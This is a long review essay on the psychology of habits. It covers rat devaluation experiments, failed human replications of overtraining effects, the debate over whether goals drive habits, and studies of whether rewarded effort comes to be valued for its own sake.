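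The researchers noticed that, with this timing, about half of the tones ended without a pellet. They tried an eight-minute tone, during which every rat earned something, and a habit formed. They then compared two groups with 30-second tones, keeping total pellets equal. Rats that earned a pellet in every tone formed a habit, and rats that earned one in only half the tones stayed goal-directed. The result held up in further experiments with six-second tones, but not when the signal was the lever itself sliding into the chamber, which produced a habit at either rate of reward. Bouton suspects that the lever is so conspicuous that an occasional missed pellet hardly weakens it as a signal.

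Bouton explains the effect by attention. In John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall's theory of learning, animals attend to a signal while its outcome is uncertain and stop once they know exactly what follows it. Bouton extends this to the animal's own behaviour. When the pellet is certain, the rat stops attending to its pressing, and the signal can trigger the press without any thought of the pellet. He also considers Nicholas Mackintosh's rival theory, in which animals attend to the best available predictor and ignore the others. A tone that always means food would then draw attention away from the press. Both theories fit the result, but the experiments did not measure attention to pressing.

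Success is often less certain when settings vary. A traveller who looks for a newspaper in a different town each day will sometimes fail to find one, whereas the regular customer at the café counter almost never does. Varied settings might therefore keep an action goal-directed both by removing the familiar cue and by making success less certain. The experiments Bouton reviews changed either the chamber or the odds of reward, but not both at once.

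### Suppressed or replaced

Bouton concludes that a rat first learns that pressing the lever brings pellets, and keeps this knowledge after pressing becomes a habit. With practice and predictable reward, the rat also forms a direct link from the place to the press. This link suppresses the earlier knowledge, but only in the place where the habit formed. Elsewhere the link is inactive, and the rat acts on the earlier knowledge again.

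He modelled this on extinction, in which an animal stops making a response that no longer brings a reward. Extinction doesn't erase the response, which often returns when the animal moves to another chamber. In general, what an animal learns first about a signal or an action carries over to new places better than what it learns second. Steinfeld cites experiments by James Nelson in which a tone first meant one thing to rats and later the opposite. The later meaning was the one tied to the chamber where the rats learned it, whichever meaning came first.

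If Bouton is right about this parallel, habits may depend on their setting because they are learned second, rather than because they are habits. An agent that acquired a fixed response before it knew anything about the outcome might carry that response into every setting. The lever experiments can't settle this, because in rats the goal-directed stage came first.

Omar Perez and Anthony Dickinson proposed a different model in 2020, in which habit learning erases the knowledge that the action brings the outcome. In their theory, an action is goal-directed while the animal experiences a link between how fast it responds and how much reward it gets. Early in training, a rat's pressing speed varies and so does its reward. Later it presses steadily and no longer experiences the link. The theory explains why habits form more easily when a lever delivers a reward after a period of time than after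 a number of presses, since pressing a timed lever faster brings little extra reward.

Bouton does not see how the model could explain, without significant modification, the return of goal-directed pressing in a new chamber. Goal-directed pressing can also return in the old chamber. In one experiment, his group swapped the usual grain pellet for a sugar pellet, or the reverse, for a single session, and an established habit became sensitive to devaluation again. In another, giving rats with a habit a different food in their home cages for half an hour just before the test also restored goal-directed pressing.

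A defender of Perez and Dickinson could attribute the first of these results to relearning, since the rats had a whole session to relearn what the lever did, but not the second, because a rat eating in its home cage has no lever to learn about. Bouton also cites other researchers' experiments in which switching off brain regions that support habits made overtrained rats goal-directed again, which should be impossible if the rats had lost the knowledge. The best evidence on the other side is the 2015 experiment, in which overtrained rats did not regain their sensitivity in a new chamber.

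Some evidence for coexistence comes from outside Vermont. Christina Gremel and Rui Costa trained mice to press the same lever in two contexts. Rewards depended on the number of presses in one and on time in the other. Pressing was goal-directed in the first context and habitual in the second. Damage to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, made pressing habitual in both contexts, and damage to a neighbouring part made it goal-directed in both.

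The unexpected food is a weak point in Bouton's account. He suggests that a surprise may count as a change of context, and that context may include time, hunger, stress and drug states. If anything that revives goal-directed behaviour can be called a change of context after the fact, the account becomes hard to refute.

### Attempts to produce habits in people

If people resemble rats, more practice should make them less sensitive to devaluation. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported this effect in 31 people who pressed keys for two snacks while lying in a brain scanner. Some practised for one day and others for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

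In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits by extra practice. In the first, 74 students practised pressing pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists, for either six or 99 trials. After the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, the students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal. A version with loud noises and a game with 43 players gave the same result. The last two attempts copied Tricomi's procedure, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. In New York, the three-day group pressed an average of 8,642 times during training and the one-day group 1,897 times, yet the two groups cut back about equally on the snack they had just eaten. In both cities, the data favoured no effect of training by nearly four to one.

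De Wit and colleagues looked for differences between their study and Tricomi's original. They had reminded people every day that they needn't press for food they didn't want, whereas Tricomi had said so only on the first day, two days before the three-day group took the test. A noisy scanner might also have stressed Tricomi's participants and made them rely on habit. Bouton suggests instead that de Wit's participants did form a habit, but some detail of the procedure switched it off, as unexpected food had done in his rats.

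The scanner now looks like an unlikely explanation. According to Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, Rani Gera and colleagues repeated the experiment with scanning and found no effect of longer training, and neither did Eva Pool and colleagues, who ran it at several sites. Both teams noticed that most people in both groups had not cut back, and concluded that the task produced habits within a single day. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think those people still wanted the food. Someone who is full can earn snacks to eat later, or press because there is nothing else to do.

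To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds worth money. After training, they told 107 students that one of the two would now cost them money. Extra training again made no difference, but this time most students adjusted. Those who did not were more likely to have misunderstood the warning. The researchers also reanalyzed the data of Pool and Gera and found that people whose appetite for the snack had fallen least also looked most habitual.

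A different test changes what the action does but not the reward. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) had people press one key in 24 two-minute blocks over three days and another in only six. Pressing earned coins 60% of the time and waiting earned nothing. Then waiting began to earn coins 90% of the time. In the largest of three experiments, with 147 students, the pressing rate fell from 0.91 per second to 0.40 for the well-practised key and to 0.38 for the other. People who kept pressing tended to believe, wrongly, that it still produced coins, so they may have been pressing to earn money.

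Practice does affect people's responses when they have to hurry. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes experiments in which people switched between two sets of learned responses. Those with extra practice leaned towards the practised set when they answered within about half a second to a second, but the bias had largely gone at two and a half to three seconds. Molinero and colleagues cite similar results from other tasks with tight deadlines. People seem to form links between signals and responses in the laboratory, but override them when they have a moment to think.

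Laboratory training is also short and concentrated, and takes place in surroundings unlike those of daily life. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* attributes the earlier failures to these features and reports a task that does produce habits. This result is recent, and the older procedures also looked promising until other laboratories tried to replicate their results.

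Rat experiments seem to be a better guide to how a new setting affects people's habits than to how practice forms them. The finding that long practice alone makes an action insensitive to its outcome has been hard to reproduce in people, even after thousands of key presses. A hungry rat has one lever, gets no instructions and can't be told that the pellets have changed. People in the laboratory usually know what the task is for and have time to reconsider, which favours goal-directed behaviour from the start. The finding that a new setting weakens habits and leaves behaviour guided by goals fits better with what people do outside the laboratory, as the students who changed university suggest. But a controlled test in people would have to establish a habit in one place and measure it in another, which requires a dependable way of producing habits.

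## Whether habits are themselves driven by goals

Some psychologists doubt that people have habits, in the sense of responses that no longer depend on a goal, because researchers have had so much trouble producing them in the laboratory. They think someone who seems to be repeating an old response is still pursuing a goal, though perhaps not the one she would name if asked. A stable setting would then determine which goal the person pursues, but would never replace a goal with a habit.

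*Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven* (Kruglanski and Szumowska, 2020) gives the fullest statement of the view that goals drive habits. One of its examples is a professor who heads for the office door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation, then notices his mistake and walks to another door. In *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reply that the familiar walk across campus triggered the old response, and that the goal of getting inside took control only when he met the barrier. Kruglanski and Szumowska would say that a leftover goal of using the old door had overridden his goal of using the new one.

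Both sides accept that he once had a reason to use that door and that he wasn't thinking about it this morning. They disagree about whether anything he wanted explains where he walked.

Psychologists have argued about whether goals drive habits since the heyday of behaviourism, when Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner treated all action as the product of the environment. Edward Tolman replied that flexible mental representations motivate all action. Wood and Neal sought a middle position, in which habits are neither simple links between stimulus and response nor automatic expressions of people's goals.

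### Substitute means

A goal leaves open how to reach it. Wood, Mazar and Neal describe a hungry person with an unnoticed wish for comfort food, who might take pizza, fried chicken or pie, whichever seems best at that moment. The same goal can produce different behaviour from day to day. A habit supplies a single response before the person has compared the alternatives. Wood, Mazar and Neal take the point that one means to a goal can substitute for another from a theory that Kruglanski and his colleagues published in 2002, which is awkward for him.

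Substitutes also distinguish habits from automatic goals, which likewise arise without conscious choice. Psychologists study automatic goals through priming, which means exposing people to words or pictures that bring an idea to mind without their realising the purpose. Wood, Mazar and Neal describe an experiment in which Hassin and colleagues (2009) primed some people with the idea of achievement, then gave everyone a task in which the correct choices changed several times without warning. The primed people learned the new choices, while the others kept making the choices that had worked before.

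An automatic goal thus seems able to adapt to new circumstances. But this is weak evidence about habits, because the unprimed people had learned their responses earlier in the same task and may just have been slow to notice the change. Achievement priming is also open to doubt. In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) repeated two much-cited experiments in which words such as "strive" and "attain" had improved people's performance on a demanding task, and could not reproduce the improvement. *Effects of priming goal pursuit on implicit sequence learning* reports two studies in which priming helped people learn a hidden sequence, but only for a while. Wood, Mazar and Neal, however, cite a 2021 review that pooled many experiments and concluded that primed achievement goals work much as conscious ones do.

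### Runners and stadium visitors

*How do habits guide behavior?* (Neal, Wood and colleagues, 2011) compares settings and goals more directly, and reports that the names of running places called running to mind but runners' goals did not. Each student named a place where they ran and two reasons for running, such as "weight" or "relax". In the main experiment, 53 students decided as quickly as they could whether strings of letters were words. Before some of the strings, the student's own place or reason flashed up for 33 milliseconds. After the place, students recognised "running" and "jogging" about 3.5 milliseconds faster for each extra point of habit strength, on a score from 0 to 16, but habit strength made no difference to their speed after the reason.

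The effect of place (p = 0.05) and the difference between places and reasons (p = 0.048) were only just significant. A slightly different group of students might not have produced a significant result.

Among students who ran at all, those with moderate running habits were quicker to link running with their reasons for it than those with weak or strong habits. Neal and colleagues suggest that the link between goal and action grows in the early stages of a habit, then gives way to a link between setting and action. If so, psychologists will find that goals drive moderately strong habits but not very strong ones.

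The runners with the strongest habits were also the most convinced that goals motivated their running, but the strength of this belief was unrelated to how quickly thoughts of their goals brought running to mind, or the reverse. Wood, Mazar and Neal describe a similar mismatch among coffee drinkers, who reported their tiredness, surroundings and coffee drinking eight times a day for a week. Habit and tiredness affected their drinking about equally, but they attributed it mostly to tiredness, even when the researchers paid them for accuracy. People are poor at judging what causes their habits, so the fact that a goal always seems a natural explanation is weak evidence that a goal is the cause.

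Neal and colleagues then tested behavior, reasoning that regular visitors to a stadium get used to speaking loudly there. They had 102 students search photographs of kitchens or sports stadiums for a hidden boot and say "boot" when they found it. Half had been told they would visit the campus stadium afterwards, which made them more inclined to be loud. When the photographs showed stadiums, students spoke about one decibel louder for each extra point on a score for visiting stadiums. The score made no difference when the photographs showed kitchens. Expecting to visit the stadium had no reliable effect on loudness.

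The score recorded how often students went to stadiums, not how they spoke there. With about 25 students in each combination of photograph and expectation, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect of goals. Students with moderate scores spoke somewhat louder if they saw photographs of stadiums and also expected to visit one, which hints at such an effect (p = 0.08).

### The student cyclist

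Neal and colleagues borrowed the promised visit from Aarts and Dijksterhuis (2000), who had used it to reach the opposite conclusion. *The automatic activation of goal-directed behaviour* proposes that once a way of travelling is habitual, the goal of getting somewhere automatically brings it to mind. For a student who cycles everywhere, wanting to get to a lecture would bring cycling to mind, but seeing the bicycle in the hall would not be enough.

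Experiments by the same pair, which Neal and colleagues summarise, fit this proposal. People who already had the goal of reaching a particular place were quicker to judge whether to use their habitual form of transport. In a later experiment, pictures of a library made people speak more softly, but only if they expected to visit one. Verplanken and Aarts, in *Habit, Attitude, and Planned Behaviour*, accordingly treat habit as a form of "goal-directed automaticity", but they also list dependence on a constant situation among its basic features.

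The results for cycling and loud speech need not conflict. Students who cycle to a lecture want to get there each time, so the wish to travel can become the cue for cycling. Raising one's voice in a stadium requires no such wish. The noise and the crowd are there on every visit, whatever its purpose, so they can become the cue instead.

A goal can trigger an action without the person choosing that action as the best way to reach it. A student who usually cycles to lectures may think of her bicycle as soon as she thinks of the lecture, without considering whether the bus would be quicker. In Aarts and Dijksterhuis's account, the journey serves a goal, but the choice of vehicle is as rigid as a habit.

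### Slips and competing goals

Kruglanski and Szumowska go further and argue that a goal drives the rigid part of a habit as well. In their view, habitual actions still respond when the outcome loses its value or becomes harder to get, but more slowly than unpractised ones, because people pay less attention to the consequences of a routine. When an action continues long after its original goal has gone, they argue that it has probably become attached to a different goal.

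Some laboratory evidence supports the view that goals drive habits. De Wit and colleagues failed to produce habits through extra practice, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found evidence that people who kept pressing for a snack still wanted it.

Slips are harder for Kruglanski and Szumowska to explain, because the person ends up somewhere he did not want to be. Neuroskeptic (2020), in the *Discover* magazine column *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?*, discusses their answer using the example of someone who drives to work instead of to the shops. In their view, the familiar road triggers a goal that conflicts with the one the driver chose, and the triggered goal wins unless he makes an effort to suppress it. They explain the Stroop effect in the same way. People who have to name the colour in which a word appears find it hard not to read the word, which Kruglanski and Szumowska attribute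 to a "well-entrenched goal to read the word".

Jan De Houwer, a psychologist at Ghent University, and his colleagues have a more specific explanation of slips. As Köster (2021) summarizes it in *Are Action Slips Goal-Directed after All?*, the person is pursuing the right goal but retrieves the wrong information about which action leads to it. The professor wants to get into the building and momentarily misremembers which door will let him in. His only goal in this account is an ordinary one, and the account implies that a well-timed reminder about the door should prevent the slip, however many times he has used the old entrance.

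De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Kicking the habit*, argued that many apparent habits in the laboratory arise because the experimenter has devalued the wrong thing. In a common laboratory game, people see pictures of fruit and press a left or right key to earn other fruit, some of it worth points. The experimenter later announces that certain fruits have lost their value, and anyone who keeps pressing for them seems to be acting from habit. De Houwer and colleagues instead announced that the responses that had earned points would no longer do so, and that the opposite responses now would. People switched even after long training, apparently because they had been pursuing points all along.

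Wood, Mazar and Neal obtained the response times from these experiments, which nobody had yet reported. If the old response still came to mind, people would have to suppress it before giving the new one, and this would slow them down on the items that the game's designers had built to produce habits. It did. With t for the number of trials since the announcement, their fitted model puts the delay at

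delay in milliseconds = 2 × (103.5 − 2.84 × t)

The 2 is there because the model codes the two kinds of item as +1 and −1. The delay is about 200 milliseconds on the first trial, 105 on the eighteenth and close to zero on the thirty-sixth, by which time people had practised the new response.

But the items designed to produce habits are also the confusing ones, because the same fruit is the signal for one key and the reward for the other. Someone deliberately working out the right answer would also be slower on them. Wood, Mazar and Neal concede that everybody had practised every item extensively, which left no little-practised items for comparison. De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023) replied in *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits* that the reanalysis was misleading and that a finer analysis of the same data supports the goal-based explanation.

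An experiment by Luque and colleagues (2020), which Wood, Mazar and Neal also cite, is better evidence that an old response lingers. When an outcome lost its value, people changed their responses correctly, but they took longer to do so after more training, under more time pressure or with larger rewards during learning. If the delay came only from confusion, it would not obviously grow with practice.

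### Whether anything could refute the goal account

Wood, Mazar and Neal mainly object that no experiment could count against the claim that "all human actions are driven by specific goals". Even if a researcher shows that an action doesn't depend on one goal, or on a hundred, a defender can always propose another.

They add that even a proponent has admitted the problem, quoting De Houwer's (2019) phrase "irrefutable claim", from *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, about the idea that some goal must lie behind the behaviour. In context, De Houwer uses the phrase to warn his own side. He proposes looking for the hidden goal, and says that if further studies don't support it, researchers should accept that the behaviour is habitual. The complaint therefore applies to Kruglanski and Szumowska but not to him.

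The complaint is right about the universal claim. "Some goal lies behind this action" doesn't specify the goal, so ruling out a finite list of goals can't refute it. The habit account has a related problem, because showing that no goal drives an action would mean excluding every goal. A devaluation test can't do that, since, as De Houwer notes, the researcher may have picked the wrong goal. Devaluation tests therefore can't refute the goal account or conclusively establish the habit account.

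Evidence can still count against a particular goal as the explanation for a habit, as the popcorn experiments show. De Houwer suggests that regular cinema-goers may find a film incomplete without popcorn, so they eat it even when it is stale. Wood, Mazar and Neal reply that these people would then have said they liked it more. That misses the point, because people can dislike the taste and still want the ritual. The second cinema experiment gives a better answer. Strong-habit eaters who had to use their non-dominant hand ate less of the stale popcorn, but someone who wants popcorn to complete the film should want it with either hand. A defender could say that the awkward hand made these people notice the taste, but then inattention, rather than the wish for a complete evening, had kept them eating.

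Wood, Mazar and Neal also collect cases in which people's behaviour did not follow their motives. In one, researchers tired some people out and then gave everyone a message about the health risks of sugar. The tired people were more persuaded than the rested ones. Yet in a tasting afterwards, tired people with a strong habit of drinking sugary drinks went on drinking them, while rested people with the same habit acted on their new opinion. In another, hungry people practised choosing carrots when a particular abstract image appeared on a screen. When the researchers later offered them chocolate sweets as well, well-practised people chose carrots more often when the image was present. An arbitrary image seems unlikely to change what someone wants to eat.

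Tiredness, stress and hurry weaken the pursuit of goals and leave habits in place, whereas a change of setting disrupts habits but not the pursuit of goals. In *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues (2022) report that occupying people's working memory has the same effect as hurry. Parkinson's disease impairs habit learning on some tasks but leaves people able to learn the same tasks flexibly and deliberately, and amnesia does roughly the reverse. Wood, Mazar and Neal infer that habits and goals depend on different processes.

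There is probably more than one process, but that doesn't show that one of them works without goals. Kruglanski and Szumowska could accept most of these findings and still hold that habits are driven by goals. A place might trigger a goal as easily as it triggers a response, and a tired person might be worse at suppressing that goal. The abstract image might have triggered the goal of choosing carrots.

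Neuroskeptic asks whether the goal account of a slip predicts anything that the habit account doesn't. It does only if the supposed goal can be reached in more than one way. Suppose the absent-minded driver finds the usual road to work closed. If he is pursuing the goal of reaching work, he should look for another route. If the familiar streets were only triggering familiar turns, he should be at a loss, and probably remember that he meant to go to the shops. The professor's case points to the habit account, because when the old door didn't open, he made no attempt to get through it by other means. A "goal" of using the old door that only one response can satisfy, and that disappears when that response fails, is just a habit.

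The choice of account also matters to anyone who wants to change a habit. If goals drove strong habits, changing people's intentions ought to change what they do. Neal and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 47 studies of persuasion and similar methods, which found that changing people's intentions changed their behaviour mainly when the behaviour was not habitual. A defender of the goal account can answer that the studies changed the wrong goals, but this doesn't help anyone decide which goals to change.

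Habits and goals therefore differ in what an agent does when circumstances change, even if psychologists never agree on the mechanism. De Houwer recommends keeping theories about the mechanism out of the definition of habit for a similar reason. He points out that a fast, automatic response might come from memories of particular past occasions rather than from a gradually strengthened link between setting and response.

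### Taking the car everywhere

Some behaviour does not fit neatly into either account. A woman might drive to work, to the supermarket, to her sister's house and to a shop three streets away, without ever considering walking or taking the bus. When the city opens a tram line past her door, she keeps driving. Her driving has no stable setting in the ordinary sense of one place and time, but psychologists who study travel treat it as a habit that has generalised, and measure it by asking about journeys to many different places.

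Aarts and Dijksterhuis supply the likely explanation. Her wish to get somewhere is a feature of the context that stays the same on every trip. She has taken the car in response to that wish thousands of times, so the wish now brings the car to mind wherever she is and wherever she's going. The car keys and a car outside are usually part of the context too.

A woman who habitually drives stays at home when she has nowhere to go, so her driving depends on a goal. She also drives in a new town, so the habit carries over to new settings. She keeps driving when the tram becomes faster and cheaper, so she isn't comparing means. If her car breaks down, she may well take the tram to her sister's house, because she still wants to get there and any route will do.

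Driving everywhere isn't always a habit. Someone who lives far from any bus stop may compare the options each time and reach the same answer. The way to find out is to make another option clearly better, make sure she knows about it, and see whether she switches. She may also enjoy driving, in which case she will probably sometimes go for a drive with no destination.

An action can thus appear in many settings without being flexible. Behavior can also be flexible but tied to one setting, when that setting triggers a goal and leaves open how to pursue it. In an example suggested by the library experiment, someone who cares about quiet only in libraries may whisper, pass a note, turn off a phone or step outside to talk.

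| | One fixed response | Any means that works |
|---|---|---|
| **A particular setting** | Eating stale popcorn at the cinema | Keeping quiet in a library by whispering, writing notes or leaving the room |
| **Many settings** | Taking the car to every destination | Seeking the news by paper, radio or neighbour, at home or away |

Moving someone to a new setting shows whether a behaviour depends on the setting, and blocking the usual means or making it worse shows whether the behaviour is flexible. Most studies of everyday habits changed the setting or measured how much it varied, and inferred flexibility from the result. That inference fails for the woman with the car, who has practised in hundreds of places and become more rigid in all of them.

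Her case also limits what varied practice can do to prevent habits. As with the travelling salesman's lunches, an action can become a habit tied to whatever stays the same from place to place, and the travel studies suggest that a goal can be the constant. A person can change the town, the hour and the company every time and still form a habit if the same goal always leads to the same response.

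## Whether means used in many settings become goals

Habit researchers have repeatedly found that when circumstances change, people and animals mostly act on the goals they already have. The woman who takes the car everywhere is an exception.

Habit research therefore directly supports the claim that existing goals still guide behavior when settings vary. It provides little evidence for or against the separate claim that people come to want a means for its own sake after it has worked in many settings, because its experiments tested whether an old action persists, not whether people have come to want it.

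The closest evidence comes from experiments on effort.

### Rats that learned to work hard

Effort is a good test case because it is a means to almost any goal, and because people and animals start out disliking it. In 1943, Clark Hull stated as a law that an animal that can get the same reward in two ways gradually settles on the one that takes less work. Rats take the shorter of two runways and press the lighter of two levers. Kukkonen (2025) describes people's dislike of mental effort as a robust finding.

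Eisenberger (1992) argued in *Learned Industriousness* that reward can weaken this dislike of effort. If hard work repeatedly ends in food or praise, the sensation of working hard takes on some of the reward's value, much as a tone does when food always follows it. This acquired value, which psychologists call secondary reward, amounts to a cached value attached to a sensation instead of to a lever or a place. Eisenberger supposed that pressing a heavy lever, running a long way and solving a hard sum all feel somewhat alike, so an animal that has come to mind effort less in one task should mind it less in others.

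Wenrich and colleagues (1967) tested this by training rats on one task and observing them on another. They fed some rats after every trip down a runway and others only after every fifteenth. All the rats then learned to press a lever that delivered food with every press. When the experimenters stopped the food, the rats that had been fed after every fifteenth trip pressed the lever more than the others.

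Those rats may simply have been used to going unrewarded, so Eisenberger and his colleagues also tested rats that were still earning food. The rats first pressed a lever, with food available at irregular intervals, until their rate was steady. Some then earned a pellet for every round trip on a runway, others earned one for every five trips, and the rest got no runway training. When the rats returned to the lever, on the same schedule as before, those that had run five trips per pellet pressed faster than they had at first, and faster than both other groups. Transfer also occurred in the opposite direction, as rats that had pressed a heavy lever for food later ran round trips at a higher rate than rats that had pressed a light one.

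Even the way rats were fed could have this effect. Some laboratories put rats' food on the cage floor, and others put it in a hopper, where the rats have to gnaw it through wire mesh. After 27 days of gnawing, but not after nine, rats kept running for longer than floor-fed rats when a runway in a different room stopped giving rewards.

The psychologist Howard Rachlin suggested to Eisenberger that the rats might have learned that food takes sustained work but still disliked the work as much as before. Eisenberger's best answer is a 1989 experiment in which rats chose between a hard press for two pellets and a light press for one, until they knew both options well. Some rats then got food in a runway after every round trip and others after every fifth, while matched rats got free food there at the same times. When the rats faced the original choice again, those that had run five trips per pellet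 chose the hard press more often than before, throughout 12 test sessions. The other groups didn't change. Since the rats already knew how many pellets each press gave, learning that food takes sustained work would have given them no new reason to switch.

The change was also specific to work, rather than a greater willingness to put up with any kind of burden. Rats that had waited a long time between free pellets were no more willing to press hard. In another experiment, long waits made rats more willing to wait for a larger reward, but hard work did not.

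### Three kinds of problem against one

Each of these rats had trained on one task. Eisenberger also had reason to expect variety to matter. He assumed that effort gains its value in a particular setting, and that the value spreads more to new settings that share more features with the old one. On this view, a student whose hard work in algebra has been rewarded would work hard in geometry, and somewhat less hard at the piano. If hard work has also been rewarded in music, carpentry and swimming, almost any new task will resemble one of them.

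Eisenberger, Masterson and McDermitt tested this in 1982 with female college students. One group solved anagrams, another did mathematics problems, another identified details in pictures or similar material, and a fourth did a mixture of all three. Every student got the same total number of problems and then wrote a short essay. The students who had done the mixture wrote the longest essays, and the best ones for their length.

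This experiment is the most direct evidence that variety helps rewarded effort spread to other tasks, because it held the amount of practice constant. But Eisenberger's review reports only the order of the groups, not the size of the differences, and the result has simpler explanations. Students who spent a whole session on anagrams may have been more bored by the time they reached the essay than students who switched between tasks. Three demanding tasks in a row may also have suggested that this experimenter expected hard work on everything. And because the essay was assigned, it measured how hard students worked when asked, not whether they would seek out hard work.

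Two further experiments suggest that variety isn't the only thing that spreads the value of effort, and that it doesn't guarantee the value will spread everywhere. In one, two experimenters took turns asking college students to find differences between pairs of cartoons. One asked for five differences per pair and the other for one. Each student then wrote a short essay for one of the two, and those writing for the more demanding experimenter wrote longer and better essays. The students' effort depended partly on who was asking, as it would if the value of effort were tied to its setting, though they may just have worked out what each experimenter would accept.

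In the other experiment, children earned money for remembering pictures. After a success, some learned to tell themselves that they did well at remembering pictures when they tried hard, and others that they did well in all their school work when they tried hard. Afterwards, the children who had used the broader description were more willing to copy out long lists of nonsense words for a larger payment. All the children had practised the same task, so the wider effect came from how they described it rather than from practising a variety of tasks.

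### Cheaper effort or wanted effort

Even if rewarded effort spreads to other settings, it may only become less unpleasant. Eisenberger accepted this and expected a trained animal to "still prefer the less strenuous of two tasks" when both earned the same reward. To see what would have to happen for a rat to want effort, suppose a pellet is worth 1 to it, a light press is not at all unpleasant, and the value of an option is the worth of its pellets minus the unpleasantness of the effort.

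| Cost of a hard press | Hard press, two pellets | Hard press, one pellet | Light press, one pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, before training | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 0.6, after training | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| −0.2, if the rat wants effort | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1 |

Before training, the rat takes the easy pellet. When the penalty for effort falls to 0.6, it chooses the hard press for two pellets, as Eisenberger's rats did, but still chooses the light press if both presses earn one. It chooses the hard press for an equal reward only when the penalty falls below zero, meaning the effort itself is rewarding. An experiment that offers more pellets for more work can't distinguish the last two rows.

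Choices people make without pay can show whether they have come to value effort for its own sake. *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (Clay, Mlynski and colleagues, 2022) tested 121 students at a German university. The students watched sequences of letters and pressed a key whenever a letter matched the one shown one, two or three places earlier, which gets much harder as the gap grows. After each of 15 blocks they received between 1 and 60 cents. One group earned more for harder blocks and, within each level of difficulty, earned more when heart measurements showed that they were exerting themselves. The other group received amounts drawn at random from the same ranges.

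Everyone then did 50 addition problems, choosing among five levels of difficulty as they went. Clay and colleagues told them that they would get no more money or feedback and that nobody could see their answers. Students who had been paid for effort chose an average level of 3.10, compared with 2.87 for the others. The difference was statistically significant after adjusting for how good students thought they were at mathematics (p = 0.029), but fell just short of significance without this adjustment (p = 0.055).

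Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment five times online with a total of 1,457 people, now paying one group simply for difficulty. The difference between groups was statistically significant in two of the five experiments, including the largest, and close to zero in another. The pooled difference was 0.22 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.33). If the choices followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person from the group paid for difficulty would pick harder problems than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time.

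So the effect is small but probably real. People in the rewarded groups solved as many problems at a given level as the others, so they weren't choosing hard problems and then coasting. It is less certain what they had learned. TU Dresden's *Learning to enjoy cognitive effort* (2022), a press summary of the study, describes the reward in the first experiment as directly determined by effort, but most of the variation in pay came from difficulty. Students in the rewarded group got 1 to 5 cents for the easiest blocks and 40 to 60 for the hardest, regardless of the effort measured from their heart activity. They could easily have learned that harder tasks pay more.

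Clay and colleagues concede that this association might have biased later choices as a habit would, even though people knew the money had stopped. They think such brief training was unlikely to create a habit, but they can't rule out a short-lived bias. The gap between the groups lasted through all 50 problems and tended to widen in the online experiments, which counts against this explanation.

Some of the difference may also come from the comparison group losing interest in hard problems, rather than the other group gaining it. The comparison group had just spent a quarter of an hour on a task where trying harder earned nothing extra, which may have put them off effort. The experiments compared only these two groups, so they can't show how much each change contributed.

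Paying people for an activity can also reduce their interest in it. Clay and colleagues cite a large body of research in which people who had been paid for something they enjoyed did less of it when the pay stopped, perhaps because they had come to think they did it for the money. Clay and colleagues therefore measured effort on a task other than the one they had paid for. If a means is always the same activity, such as reading the news, rewarding it could make people want it less for its own sake.

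### Further tests up to 2026

In a later experiment, Lin and colleagues (2024) rewarded adults for choosing harder tasks, then looked at their choices after the rewards stopped. Some psychologists cite the study as showing that people kept choosing harder tasks. In *A Comment on "An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort"*, Brooker and Lo Iacono (2025) reran the analysis and reproduced the results, but describe them more cautiously. They report limited evidence that people remained more willing to choose harder tasks without reward, and mixed evidence that the effect carried over to an unrelated task.

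Wang, Radovanovic and colleagues (2024), in *Practice what you preach*, studied 80 children aged four and five. An adult told all of them that trying their best was the most important thing. The children then searched pictures for hidden items. Half earned stickers for the time they spent trying and half for the items they found, and both groups earned about the same number. Next the children got a puzzle box that was secretly glued shut, with no stickers on offer. Those who had earned stickers for trying kept trying to open it longer (p = 0.01).

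The setup is a fair imitation of a classroom, but it is weak evidence that the children wanted effort for itself. They ended both the picture game and the puzzle by ringing a bell, so children who earned a sticker for every 24 seconds had good reason to learn not to ring it. Wang and colleagues also compared consistent with inconsistent messages from the adult, so the other half may have persisted less because the adult had praised trying and then rewarded something else.

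People can choose hard work without enjoying it. *The pleasure of effort* (Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues, 2025) tested for enjoyment using electrodes on the muscles used to smile and frown. In the study, 194 people did the letter task. One group was paid according to a heart measurement of effort, and the other received the same amounts in a random order. Everyone then did 40 unpaid addition problems. In the seconds after a hard problem, the smiling muscle was more active in people who had been paid for effort. The difference was about 12 percentage points, with activity measured as a percentage of its level before the problem.

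But the groups did not differ in how much they said they wanted to do the problems or liked them, and the statistical evidence strongly favoured no difference in either rating. Their muscle responses before and during the problems did not differ either. If people had come to want effort, we might expect them to look forward to it.

Kraus and colleagues considered whether the smiles expressed relief that a hard problem was over. They rejected this because, in the group paid for effort, more muscle activity after hard problems went with higher ratings of liking. However, they found this link only between people, with those who smiled more on average also giving higher ratings. If each smile expressed enjoyment of the problem just solved, the link should also appear from one problem to the next within the same person, but they found no reliable link of this kind. The group paid for effort also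 lost 11 people to misunderstandings and equipment faults, while the other group lost three, which makes the groups slightly less comparable.

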